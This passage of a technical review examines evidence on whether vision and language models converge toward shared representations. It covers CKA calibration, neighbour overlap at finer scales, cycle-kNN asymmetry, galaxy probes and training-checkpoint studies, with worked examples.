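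The five animals from the neighbour-overlap example show an extreme case of this. Model A places dog, wolf, cat, mouse and jellyfish at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 20, so its tree links them in that order. Model B places them at 53, 55, 50, 46 and 30, so its tree runs from jellyfish to mouse, cat, dog and wolf. The trees share three of their four edges: dog–wolf, cat–mouse and mouse–jellyfish. The resulting score of 0.75 reflects only local relations, not agreement about the layout of all five animals, because every edge in both trees joins some animal to its nearest neighbour.

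In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues examined, about 88% of the shared tree edges were nearest-neighbour edges, so the high correlation between tree overlap and neighbour overlap is unsurprising. The other 12% join separate groups and are the ones relevant to global structure. Models share more of these edges than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that the number grows with model size.

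You et al. acknowledge that single edges in a tree need not be long and that the tree does not capture all of the global geometry. This does not undermine their distinction between relations and distances, which also holds for neighbour overlap alone. Their claim that relations converge at the global scale has much less support, because most of the rise in similarity could come from the nearest neighbours.

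### How calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also challenge the evidence against a global rise. Their argument starts from the chance level of linear CKA, which for $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{n-1}.$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of directions along which the two representations vary. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.01 if both numbers are 10, and about 0.20 if both are 200. The chance level can therefore differ greatly between layers of the same model.

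When researchers shuffle the inputs and keep the highest score over all layers, the result tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level. The highest score on the real pairing may come from quite different layers. Calibration then subtracts one layer pair's chance level from another layer pair's score. In an invented example, a smaller and a larger language model are each compared with the same vision model:

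| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best layer pair | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Chance level of that layer pair | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance level of any layer pair | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated with the best pair's own chance level | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Calibrated with the highest chance level | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The larger model matches the vision model better at the best-matching layers, but it also has another layer with many effective directions, which is enough to turn the rise in similarity into a fall.

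Similarly, calibrating the maximum for LLaMA-1 changed the measured CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from features of individual models, without information about how well two models matched. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend with language-model size. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

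The calibration of Gröger and colleagues still works for its original purpose of testing whether a pair of models has any similarity at all. Researchers who search over layers need a threshold that allows for the search, and the method provides one. It is less suited to comparing how strongly different pairs are aligned, because the threshold varies with properties of the models that have nothing to do with their agreement.

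The results for unbiased CKA are harder to explain this way. Shi and colleagues show that a debiased version of CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. If this applies to the unbiased CKA that Gröger and colleagues used, calibration should have changed the scores very little. Yet the correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Either the raw scores differed so little between models that tiny corrections could erase the trend, in which case there was little global rise to explain, or something else in the procedure caused the fall.

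It is therefore unclear whether global similarity rises with scale. The finding that neighbour overlap rises holds either way, because the overlap expected by chance is the same for all layers and models.

### What a survey of different models can show

A survey can establish that, among the models tested, the more capable ones have more similar representations. Both the common-endpoint reading and the tendency reading require at least this, so a flat or falling trend in neighbour overlap would have counted against both over the range tested.

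The evidence for that direction is narrower than 204 pairs might suggest. Each of the 12 language models appears 17 times, so the trend is based on only 12 levels of language ability. The models come from three families released in 2022 and 2023. Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues used the same 1,024 image–caption pairs as Huh and colleagues, and largely the same models. Their agreement on neighbour overlap shows that the result holds up under different analyses, but doesn't replicate it in new models. The comparisons with video add new inputs and some new vision models, but use nearly all the same language models. These studies leave open whether the rise continues in newer models and on larger sets of inputs.

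A survey of trained models compares their final representations, so it cannot show that any model's representation moved closer to the others during training. If each generation grows taller than the last, a survey on a single day will find that older people are shorter, but this doesn't mean that anyone shrank. Likewise, a large model's representation may be more similar to those of vision models than a small model's is, even though neither moved closer to them in the later part of training.

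Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in release date, training data and training recipe. Suppose an older family of language models comes in sizes of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and every member has a neighbour overlap of 0.08 with a given vision model. A newer family, with cleaner training data, comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 65 billion, and every member scores 0.12. Size makes no difference within either family, but a plot of all six models shows overlap rising with size.

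The rise within families that You and colleagues report is evidence against this explanation for the language models they studied. It does not fully isolate the effect of size, because developers may train the larger models in a family on more data or with different settings. A family in which only size varied would come close to a path in the formal sense, with one recipe $r$ and increasing $s$. Comparing its members would show how the recipe's result changes with size, but not how any single network changes during training.

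The problem is worse for the 78 vision models. Some belong to families, such as DINOv2, whose members share their architecture, objective and data and differ mainly in size. But the trend that Huh and colleagues report comes from grouping all 78 by competence, so it mixes differences in size with differences in the other three. Developers of strong models also copy what has worked for others. If each training recipe led to its own fixed representation, and later developers chose increasingly similar recipes, similarity would rise across a survey even though no recipe made its models converge with those of another. If developers then chose more varied recipes, the trend could reverse without any change in how training works.

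## Surveys of trained models: how far agreement goes and toward what

Models have a common endpoint only if they approach full agreement and the same representation, so rising similarity alone is not enough. Vision and language models are still far from full agreement, especially on fine distinctions. Researchers have proposed that they might be approaching the structure of language, the physical properties of objects, or a set of attributes that describe each object.

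### Larger sets of inputs

In a set as small as the 1,024 captioned images that Huh and colleagues used, an image's nearest neighbour may not resemble it much. A bus may be the nearest neighbour of a car in two models simply because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of images, closer matches are available, and the nearest one may differ between the models. In an example from *Back into Plato's Cave*, the nearest neighbour in the vision model is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same model of car.

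In that paper, Sophia Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 images as queries but searched for their nearest neighbours in much larger sets. For ten neighbours, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 in the original set (1.35 shared neighbours per image) to 0.008 among 15 million images (about one shared neighbour for every 12 images). For the single nearest neighbour, overlap fell from 0.058 to 0.001. An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but most of the remaining matches in the researchers' examples were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

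Overlap stayed roughly constant as the set grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set's size. For 15 million images, this means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse structure, such as broad categories, but not fine structure. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues described as local were quite broad.

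Overlap also fell when the researchers replaced the captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, so poor captions alone don't explain the fall. It still fell when they chose the best layers again for each set size, and when they used other models. Agreement fell much less between models that take the same kind of input. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of inputs at every set size up to a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on 35% to 45%.

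### A finer scale rather than a loss of agreement

Shi and colleagues reply that a larger set with the same number of neighbours tests the models at a finer scale. Suppose two maps of a country differ by about 5 km in where they place everything. The ten cities closest to the capital will be mostly the same on both maps, but the ten houses closest to a given house will not. The maps are equally accurate in both tests, but the second requires much more accuracy.

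The same holds for neighbour lists. Imagine a boundary around an input in model A that encloses its $k$ nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove that the expected number of neighbours the two models don't share is close to the number of inputs that are inside this boundary in model A but outside it in model B. The proof assumes, roughly, that the other inputs are independent draws. As the set of inputs grows, the boundary moves inward, so smaller mismatches are enough to move an input across it.

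With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the image set grew from 256 to 16,384 images. The images came from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The rate of decline depended strongly on the models compared.

| Models compared | Typical change in overlap when the set becomes four times larger |
|---|---|
| Two small language models that differ only in their random seed | −1% |
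| Two vision models | −25% |
| A vision model and a language model | −55% |
| Chance | −75% |

A finer scale therefore exposes existing mismatches and doesn't lower the overlap of every pair. These mismatches are much larger between vision and language models than between two runs of the same recipe. When Shi and colleagues held fixed the share of inputs that count as neighbours, the scores for 10 and 100 neighbours differed by no more than 4%. They also planned to test how well their theorem predicts overlap in real models, but none of their methods for estimating the necessary quantities passed a preliminary check.

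The two papers disagree less than they might seem to. Koepke and colleagues also describe their larger sets as a finer test. The reply shows that 0.135 and 0.008 are scores on different tests, so the drop doesn't mean that agreement between the models fell. But it doesn't refute the finding that vision and language models represent fine distinctions differently.

### Several captions for one picture

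Neighbour overlap can also fall when each image has several captions. The original comparison paired each image with one caption. Suppose instead that every image has 11. A caption's ten nearest neighbours may then be the ten other captions for the same image. The vision model has only one copy of that image, so the image's ten nearest neighbours are other images. In that case the overlap is zero, even if the two models agree perfectly about which images are alike.

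When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of captions per image to 11, overlap fell from 0.110 to 0.008. When they instead increased the number of generated images per caption to 12, it fell from 0.119 to 0.012. CKA varied by no more than 0.03 in either test. The researchers treat the drops in overlap as a limitation of that score, not as evidence that the models disagree.

### Broad categories and finer detail

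To find out what the models do agree on, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with generated captions of various lengths. They measured agreement with CKA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. They compared the agreement between vision and language models with that between two vision models.

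| Comparison | Vision–language score as a share of the vision–vision score |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, images within the same class | 77–85% |
| RSA, class averages | about 84% |

The last figure is a score of 0.79 divided by 0.94, the score of the least similar pair of vision models.

The table only partly supports Koepke and colleagues' interpretation that the models agree on categories and disagree on the details within them. Relative to the agreement between vision models, vision and language models agree about as well within classes as they do on class averages. Their agreement falls furthest short when all images are compared together, where nearly every pair of images spans two classes. The models seem to differ on how close a particular photograph of a dog is to a particular photograph of a truck, and averaging over each class hides this.

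Another test gives better evidence that the shared structure is coarse. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when computed on only the three directions along which each representation varies most, and 0.55 when computed on all directions. Between two vision models or two language models, including all directions lowered RSA by at most 0.02. Models that take the same kind of input therefore agree on the remaining directions too, so those directions are not just noise.

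Longer captions brought vision and language models closer together, but the improvement stopped between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues infer that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information, not from what the captions leave out. However, a caption can get longer without adding much information. Five hundred words may still not describe the exact texture of a dog's fur, and a single model wrote all the captions, so the longer ones may have added little useful detail. Some of the gap could therefore still be due to missing information, even though longer captions of this kind don't close it.

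### Whether recent language models still follow the trend

Agreement that is far from complete could still be rising. To check this, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line relating benchmark scores to overlap with DINOv2 for 19 language models from the original study, then used it to predict the overlap of 36 newer models. Besides HellaSwag and GSM8K, the benchmarks were Wikitext (predicting text), ARC (science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and LogiQA2 (logic).

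The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the models in question. A negative value means the predictions are worse than that average.

| Benchmark | $R^2$, original 19 models | $R^2$, newer 36 models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 |
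| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old trend partly continues for the two benchmarks closest to ordinary language modelling, but fails for the four that test knowledge and reasoning. It also fails for newer models trained only to predict text. The predictions fail on all six benchmarks when calibrated CKA or RSA replaces neighbour overlap.

$R^2$ can be negative even while alignment is still rising. Suppose three new models have overlaps of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, and the line predicts 0.17, 0.19 and 0.21. The overlap rises steadily, but $R^2$ is −13.5 because the line predicts too steep a rise. Koepke and colleagues base their conclusion on the plotted scores as well as $R^2$. On the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, models that beat the strongest of the original 19 did not have higher overlap with DINOv2.

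Several possible explanations for this levelling off are compatible with a common endpoint. Developers have focused heavily on reasoning, so scores on these benchmarks may have risen without a matching improvement in how models represent everyday scenes. The vision models may also be limiting agreement. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the researchers did not improve the vision and language models together. This check also used the short original captions, whereas the continuing rise that Herbst and colleagues found depended on cleaner, more informative ones.

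### What partial agreement says about an endpoint

Low overlap at a fine scale shows that current models have not reached a common endpoint on fine distinctions, but it leaves open whether models ever will. Let $e_s$ be the typical mismatch between two models of size $s$, and let $r_n$ be the typical distance from an input to its tenth neighbour in a set of $n$ inputs. Overlap will be high when $e_s$ is small compared with $r_n$. If $e_s$ shrinks to zero as models grow, overlap on any fixed set will approach 1. But for any two models with some mismatch left, a large enough set will make $r_n$ small and the overlap low. A low score on 15 million images is therefore compatible with a common endpoint.

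A better test is whether agreement at a fine scale rises as models improve. Using a million images and ten neighbours, Koepke and colleagues found that stronger language models no longer had clearly higher overlap with DINOv2. The trend returned when they compared 1% of the set instead. This suggests that the known trend is limited to coarse structure, which is some evidence against an endpoint on fine distinctions.

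The evidence is weak, though, because differences between models are hard to detect when scores are this close to zero, and much of the remaining overlap could come from near-duplicates that any competent model would match. The test also covers only vision and language models, which receive different information about each scene. Two vision models overlap more, and their overlap declines more slowly as the set grows, so an endpoint among vision models remains more plausible than one shared by vision and language models.

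### Language as the target

Even complete agreement among models would not show what they were converging toward. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, propose that models are converging toward the structure of language. The name refers to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of his language are the limits of his world.

Scores such as CKA and neighbour overlap are symmetric, so they give the same number whichever model comes first. Zhang and colleagues use an asymmetric score called cycle-kNN. Start with an input $i$ and find its $k$ nearest neighbours in model Y. Then find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each of those in model X. If $i$ is among them, the cycle succeeds. The score is the share of inputs for which this happens:

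$$C(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, i \in \bigcup_{j \in N_k^Y(i)} N_k^X(j) \Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is relatively high if a step in Y tends to lead to inputs from which a step in X leads back to the start.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to 58 models: 29 language models, 22 vision models and 7 models of point clouds, which describe an object's shape as a set of points in space. With ten neighbours, the average score was about 0.01 higher from vision to language than from language to vision. The vision-to-language score was higher in 83% of the 638 pairs of vision and language models. The gap was 0.03 between point clouds and language and about 0.05 between point clouds and vision. They interpret these gaps as movement, with vision models approaching language more than language models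 approach vision, and conclude that language is the attractor.

But a survey of finished models cannot show that any of them moved. The paper's own proof that the score can be asymmetric uses two lists of six numbers that nobody trained:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 26 | 49 | 60 | 87 | 90 |
| Y | 34 | 56 | 58 | 57 | 63 | 37 |

With $k = 2$, the score is 5/6 from X to Y and 3/6 from Y to X. This gap is over 30 times the corresponding gap for vision and language, even though neither list is approaching the other.

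Zhang and colleagues also generated pairs of artificial datasets in which one version was more scattered than the other. The difference in scatter alone produced a gap, and the gap grew with that difference. They see this as the mechanism behind the attraction of language, since language models' representations are among the most compact. But the gap could simply reflect how scattered the two representations are, not whether one is moving toward the other.

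Average distance, the paper's measure of compactness, cannot produce the gap by itself either. If we add one neuron whose activation is 1 for every input to vectors of length 1, then rescale the vectors to length 1, every distance shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and the representation becomes more compact. But every input keeps the same neighbours, so cycle-kNN does not change in either direction.

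If models were moving toward language, one might expect the gap to change with scale. Zhang and colleagues found that it does not depend on the number of parameters, from 5.7 million to 72 billion. They present this as a sign of robustness, but a constant gap looks more like a fixed difference between kinds of data than evidence of movement. The short texts for the point clouds, which give each object's category and briefly describe its shape, may also be more alike than the objects themselves. That would make the language representations more compact from the start.

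The measurements also have problems. The researchers report a positive gap for every $k$ they tried, including $k = 1$, but they also prove that the gap must be zero at $k = 1$ if no distances tie. A second asymmetric score, based on CKA, gave the same direction for vision and language but the opposite direction for point clouds and vision. They warn that this score also depends on the widths of the representations.

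Zhang and colleagues' other evidence is that language models agree more with one another (average CKA 0.90) than vision models (0.86) or point cloud models (0.44) do. Agreement among language models could also come from similar designs and overlapping training text. To show which type of model moves toward the other, researchers would have to compare a vision model at several stages of training with a fixed language model, and then do the reverse. Zhang and colleagues leave measurements during training to future work, so the claim that language is the attractor remains a conjecture.

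### The physical properties of galaxies

Most surveys compare models only with each other. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) also compares them with astronomers' estimates of a galaxy's redshift (how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, which indicates distance), its stellar mass, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass. If models approach a representation of reality, the better ones should encode such properties more accurately and also resemble one another more.

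The researchers tested 11 families of models, nearly all of which had little or no training on astronomical data. They fitted linear probes to predict the three properties from each model's representations of 45,000 galaxies. Larger models were generally more accurate. The rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.59 for images from a ground-based telescope and 0.51 for infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope.

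The more accurately probes recovered the properties from a model, the more neighbours it shared with models from other families, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.46 for the two kinds of image. Similarity measured by CKA showed no significant trend. Borrell and colleagues therefore side with the Aristotelian hypothesis.

They also compared image models with a model trained on galaxy spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Image models that better encoded the properties shared more neighbours with the spectrum model, even after the researchers allowed for model size. The comparison used 18,600 galaxies, so ten neighbours are about 0.05% of the set, a much finer scale than in the original comparison of images and captions. Borrell and colleagues argue that physical content must explain the match, because images and spectra share almost no low-level statistics.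 But images and spectra both contain information about a galaxy's colour, and models might match on colour without representing much else about the galaxy.

A further test links the agreement to the three properties more directly. Removing the directions that the probes used lowered both neighbour overlap and CKA in all 21 pairs of vision models tested, whereas removing randomly chosen directions did not lower either measure. The properties, or things closely correlated with them, therefore account for part of the agreement.

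DINOv3, a family of vision models, didn't fit the pattern. Its developers trained the smaller models to imitate the largest one, a process called distillation. Larger students generally matched this teacher more closely than smaller ones did, but they matched models from other families less. Probes still recovered the galaxies' properties from the larger students at least as well. Models can therefore represent the world as well or better while becoming less like other models. Borrell and colleagues excluded DINOv3 from most of their later tests, including the comparison across families, so the positive trends describe the remaining models. They also caution that distillation may not be the cause, because the DINOv3 models differ in other aspects of their training.

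Using measured properties makes the idea of a common target more concrete, but three numbers leave most of a representation unspecified. Two models could both encode a galaxy's mass perfectly even if one representation were a stretched version of the other, and a linear probe would not detect the difference. The results support the view that better models share more information about the world, but they don't show that the models are approaching a single way of arranging that information.

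### Shared attributes with different weights

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that what models share is a record of which attributes each object has. A dog is an animal, furry and often a pet, for example, and lacks thousands of other attributes. They write a model's representation of an object $x$ as

$$f(x) = A\,\big(Z(x) \odot M(x)\big) + \eta(x).$$

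$Z(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes $x$ has, and it is the same for every model. The weights $M(x)$ give the importance of each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The matrix $A$ assigns each attribute a direction in the model's vector space, and $\eta(x)$ is noise. The weights, directions and noise can differ between models.

This can explain why models agree on rough neighbourhoods but not on exact distances. In an invented example, four animals share the attribute "animal" and differ in the rest. The dog is furry and a pet, the wolf is furry and wild, the goldfish is a pet and a swimmer, and the shark is wild and a swimmer. Both models represent each attribute as a separate direction, perpendicular to the others, with no noise. Model A gives "furry" twice the weight of the other attributes, while model B gives "pet" double weight.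 The table shows each animal's similarity to the dog, with all vectors rescaled to length 1.

| Animal | Similarity to the dog in model A | Similarity to the dog in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Goldfish | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Shark | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In both models, the dog's two nearest neighbours are the wolf and the goldfish, but which of them is nearer differs. Two models can therefore match coarsely and differ in detail even when they have identical information about every animal. Bangachev and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise is small and the attributes' directions are nearly perpendicular, objects that share many attributes must be close together in every model, and objects that are close together must share some attributes. Between these limits, the order of an object's neighbours can vary from model to model.

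A test of this account used sparse autoencoders, which re-express each vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for these features than for the original vectors, especially between models that take different kinds of input. That would be expected if the features captured shared attributes, but it could also happen because the procedure discards small details on which models differ, whether or not the remaining features match real attributes. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

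Evidence for the noise term comes from comparing language models with text-embedding models, which produce vectors meant to capture the meaning of a text. Overlap was higher for common words than for rare ones, and it fell roughly in a straight line as $1/\sqrt{F}$ increased, where $F$ is a word's frequency. Statistical errors usually shrink in the same way, halving when the amount of data quadruples. The pattern also held among words that every model encodes as a single token, and within a single part of speech, such as nouns.

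On this account, more data should remove some but not all of the disagreement between models. Noise would shrink as models saw more examples of each object, but models could still weight attributes differently, because an attribute's importance may depend on what a model learns to do. Models might then come to share the same attributes while still disagreeing about which objects are closest.

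## Following models through training and after different histories

Surveys of finished models cannot show whether training made them more alike. Researchers have looked for this effect more directly by comparing checkpoints, copies of a network saved at intervals during training. They have also given two networks different early training, then trained both on the same material to see whether the resulting differences disappear.

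### What a shared destination predicts

Suppose training moves two networks toward the same representation, $x^*$. As their distances from $x^*$ shrink to zero, the distance between them must too, so their similarity should generally increase for as long as they are still approaching $x^*$. If different training histories have made two networks less alike, enough further training on the same task should make them similar again.

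Similarity can also rise at first when networks have separate targets. In the earlier example with targets at 4 and 6, the gap shrinks quickly but never gets below 2. The endpoint and tendency readings therefore differ mainly in what they predict for later training. If similarity stops rising close to full agreement, the networks may have reached $x^*$. If it stops well short of that while the networks are still improving, a common destination becomes less likely.

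This argument covers only one path, the length of training, and leaves open what happens as networks grow.

### Most similarity appears early

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compares pairs of image classifiers, trained from different random seeds, after each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). Its main score is a version of Procrustes based on correlation. On ImageNet, most of the rise in similarity came in the first of 80 epochs, long before accuracy peaked. Vision transformers and networks trained without labels showed the same pattern. The finished classifiers matched best in their earliest layers and less well in deeper ones, so the scores didn't level off simply because they had reached their maximum.

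The same paper followed Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released many checkpoints. Among models with 160 million parameters that differed only in random seed, similarity peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, about 3% of training, then stayed level or declined slightly. The models' predictions kept improving until training ended at 300 billion tokens.

The timing is much the same across architectures. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba. Pythia uses attention to access every earlier token, whereas Mamba compresses them into a state of fixed size. The paper measured neighbour overlap on 10,000 tokens of text, with $k = 10$. By 5,000 steps, about 4% of training, Pythia already matched Mamba about as well as it ever would. A version of CKA that first evens out the variance across directions gave the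 same timing.

Mamba has no public intermediate checkpoints, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared every stage of Pythia's training with the finished Mamba. Because Mamba was fixed, any rise in similarity must come from changes in Pythia. But the comparison doesn't show when Mamba reached the same neighbourhoods, or whether two models training at the same time approach each other steadily.

Pythia's global geometry took longer to settle. The evenness with which its vectors spread over the available directions, and the share of their variance along the strongest direction, stabilised after about 25% of training. The effective number of directions in use first rose and then fell. These measures describe Pythia alone, so their settling doesn't mean that Pythia had come to match Mamba. In the finished models, Pythia's vectors vary mostly along one dominant direction, while Mamba's are spread much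 more evenly. The two models' neighbourhoods become similar early, but their overall shapes end up different, as one would expect if each architecture had its own target for global geometry.

Two other results fit the early timing. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities without showing them the coordinates. The models' internal arrangement of the cities was essentially fixed in the first 15% of training, while accuracy was still rising. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that models' similarity to recordings of brain activity rises before their task performance does. This similarity rose during roughly the first 10% of training in the middle layers of language models and then declined moderately, but it rose steadily throughout training in vision models.

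The way similarity is scored may also explain part of the plateau. If a network represents one feature with variance 10 and later learns a second, independent feature with variance 1, the CKA between its earlier and later representations is still 0.995, even if the new feature matters a lot for the task. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss gradual changes of this kind.

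### Predictions can diverge as they improve

Similarity need not rise steadily even when every model is getting better. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much Pythia models with different seeds disagreed about the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, $p$ and $q$,

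$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is zero when the predictions are identical. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, for five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

| Training steps | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Every token about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Tokens according to their overall frequency | Rises sharply |
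| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens according to context, increasingly | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Tokens according to context, with more use of patterns from earlier in the text | Rises slowly in larger models, stays roughly level in the smallest |

The models kept improving throughout, even while their agreement fell. An invented example shows how this can happen. Four tokens could come next, with true probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. At first, two models both give each token 0.25, so they agree perfectly, and the divergence of the truth from either prediction is 0.19. Later, model A predicts 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, while model B predicts 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. That divergence has fallen to 0.03 for both models, but the divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.10.

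Two models may therefore agree early in training only because they have learned the same simple thing. The Pythia models agreed strongly at step 256 because they all predicted tokens by frequency, not because they were close to their final predictions.

The later rise in agreement fits the idea of a common endpoint better, especially since it was faster in larger models. But for rare tokens, agreement was lower at the end of training than at the start, before the models had learned anything. Content words such as nouns and verbs also ended with less agreement than function words such as "the". Fehlauer and colleagues tested models only up to 410 million parameters, so larger models might agree on rare tokens too.

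These results concern outputs, which can become more alike even when the layers that produce them do not. The slow rise in output similarity began at about 4 billion tokens and continued in the larger models to the end of training. Kapoor and colleagues found no continuing rise in the similarity of representations in the 160-million-parameter models. The comparison is loose because the two research groups used different texts and measures, but it gives no sign that more similar predictions were making the representations more similar.

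### Inputs, architecture or solution?

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics, architecture and early training dynamics cause most of the similarity, and that the final solution to the task contributes very little. They present this as a challenge to the contravariance principle and to Huh and colleagues' view that models align because few representations can do well at many tasks. They argue that if models aligned for this reason, similarity should arise when the networks become good at the task, not before.

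Architecture alone can't account for the similarity, since untrained networks of the same design matched much less well. Training raised the average score by about 145% in the earlier half of the layers and 494% in the deeper half. So the similarity depends partly on what the networks learn, and the dispute is about whether they learn it from the images alone or also from the task.

Learning the task could still explain why the networks became similar so early. One epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs, enough for a network to learn a good deal about classifying them. Kapoor and colleagues did not determine when within the first epoch the similarity arose. They did compare checkpoints with a fully trained network, and found that similarity to it also rose mostly in the first epoch. They take this as further evidence against the task explanation, but it also means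 that after one epoch a network's representation already resembled a fully trained one. Two networks could match at that point because both had found most of the same solution, with later training mainly refining how they used it.

An older experiment separates the effect of images from that of labels more directly. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five networks on a set of small photographs with the correct labels and five on the same photographs with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Their measure finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which activations correlate best, and it treats representations that differ only by an invertible linear map as identical.

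In the early layers, all ten networks were about equally similar, whichever labels they had, so the images and the architecture seem to be enough to produce that similarity. In the later layers, networks with correct labels were much more alike than networks with shuffled ones. All five memorising networks had the same shuffled labels, so sharing labels was not enough to make them as alike as the others; the labels also had to fit the images. Park's study had a similar result. Its networks' representations settled early, but models trained on different tasks about the same cities arranged those cities quite differently.

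Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion is therefore convincing for early layers but too strong for deeper ones. Their results do count against the idea that networks steadily become more alike for as long as they improve. The networks might all have reached a shared solution early in training, but then the substantial mismatch that remains in deeper layers needs another explanation.

### Reversed histories, then the same training

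Checkpoints show when networks become similar, but not whether they would become similar again if they were pushed apart. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested this with small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for ten more, while the other trained on the same groups in reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. Networks tend to forget earlier tasks, so without this last phase the comparison would mostly show which digits each network had seen last.

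Mutlu measured the difference between the networks as

$$H = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}_2 + \mathrm{CKA}_3}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{CKA}_2$ compares their second layers and $\mathrm{CKA}_3$ their third, the last layer before the output. Two networks with identical kernels in both layers would have $H = 0$. A pair counted as matched in behaviour once both networks had at least 97% accuracy and the gap between them was no more than 0.2 percentage points, a rule set in advance.

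Of 20 pairs, 16 met this rule within 10,000 updates of the final phase. When they met it, their average $H$ was 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153), and none had an $H$ below 0.103. After the full 10,000 updates, the average over all 20 pairs was 0.153.

Five pairs then had a much longer final phase of 50,000 updates, which is about 128 passes through the final training set and more than ten times as many updates as the two earlier phases together. The average $H$ was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. With only five pairs, the increase could be chance, and Mutlu does not claim that the difference keeps growing. But the difference showed no sign of disappearing, even though the networks' accuracies ended only 0.18 percentage points apart on average.

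### The three controls

To test one possible explanation, that a network's history had destroyed some of the information it needed, Mutlu froze all 40 networks after 10,000 updates and trained new linear probes on their third layers. With 25 labelled examples per digit, probes did about 1 percentage point better on networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. With 500 examples, the difference was only 0.09 points, well within the 0.5-point margin Mutlu had chosen for practical equivalence. Both kinds of network therefore contained much the same information about the digits, but arranged it differently.

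The effect might also have come from learning separate sets of digits, so a second control used all ten digits in both early tasks, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. The final phase mixed upright and rotated digits. All five pairs reached matching accuracy, at which point $H$ averaged 0.162.

The third control compared two activation functions, ReLU and LeakyReLU. With ReLU, a neuron whose input is always negative stops learning. LeakyReLU lets a hundredth of a negative input through, so the neuron can keep learning. Networks with LeakyReLU were unstable at the original learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.05, so Mutlu used 0.04 for both functions. The table gives the average $H$ over five pairs.

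| Updates in the final phase | ReLU, rate 0.05 | ReLU, rate 0.04 | LeakyReLU, rate 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.153 | 0.130 | 0.131 |
| 25,000 | 0.163 | 0.134 | 0.117 |
| 50,000 | 0.190 | 0.155 | 0.115 |

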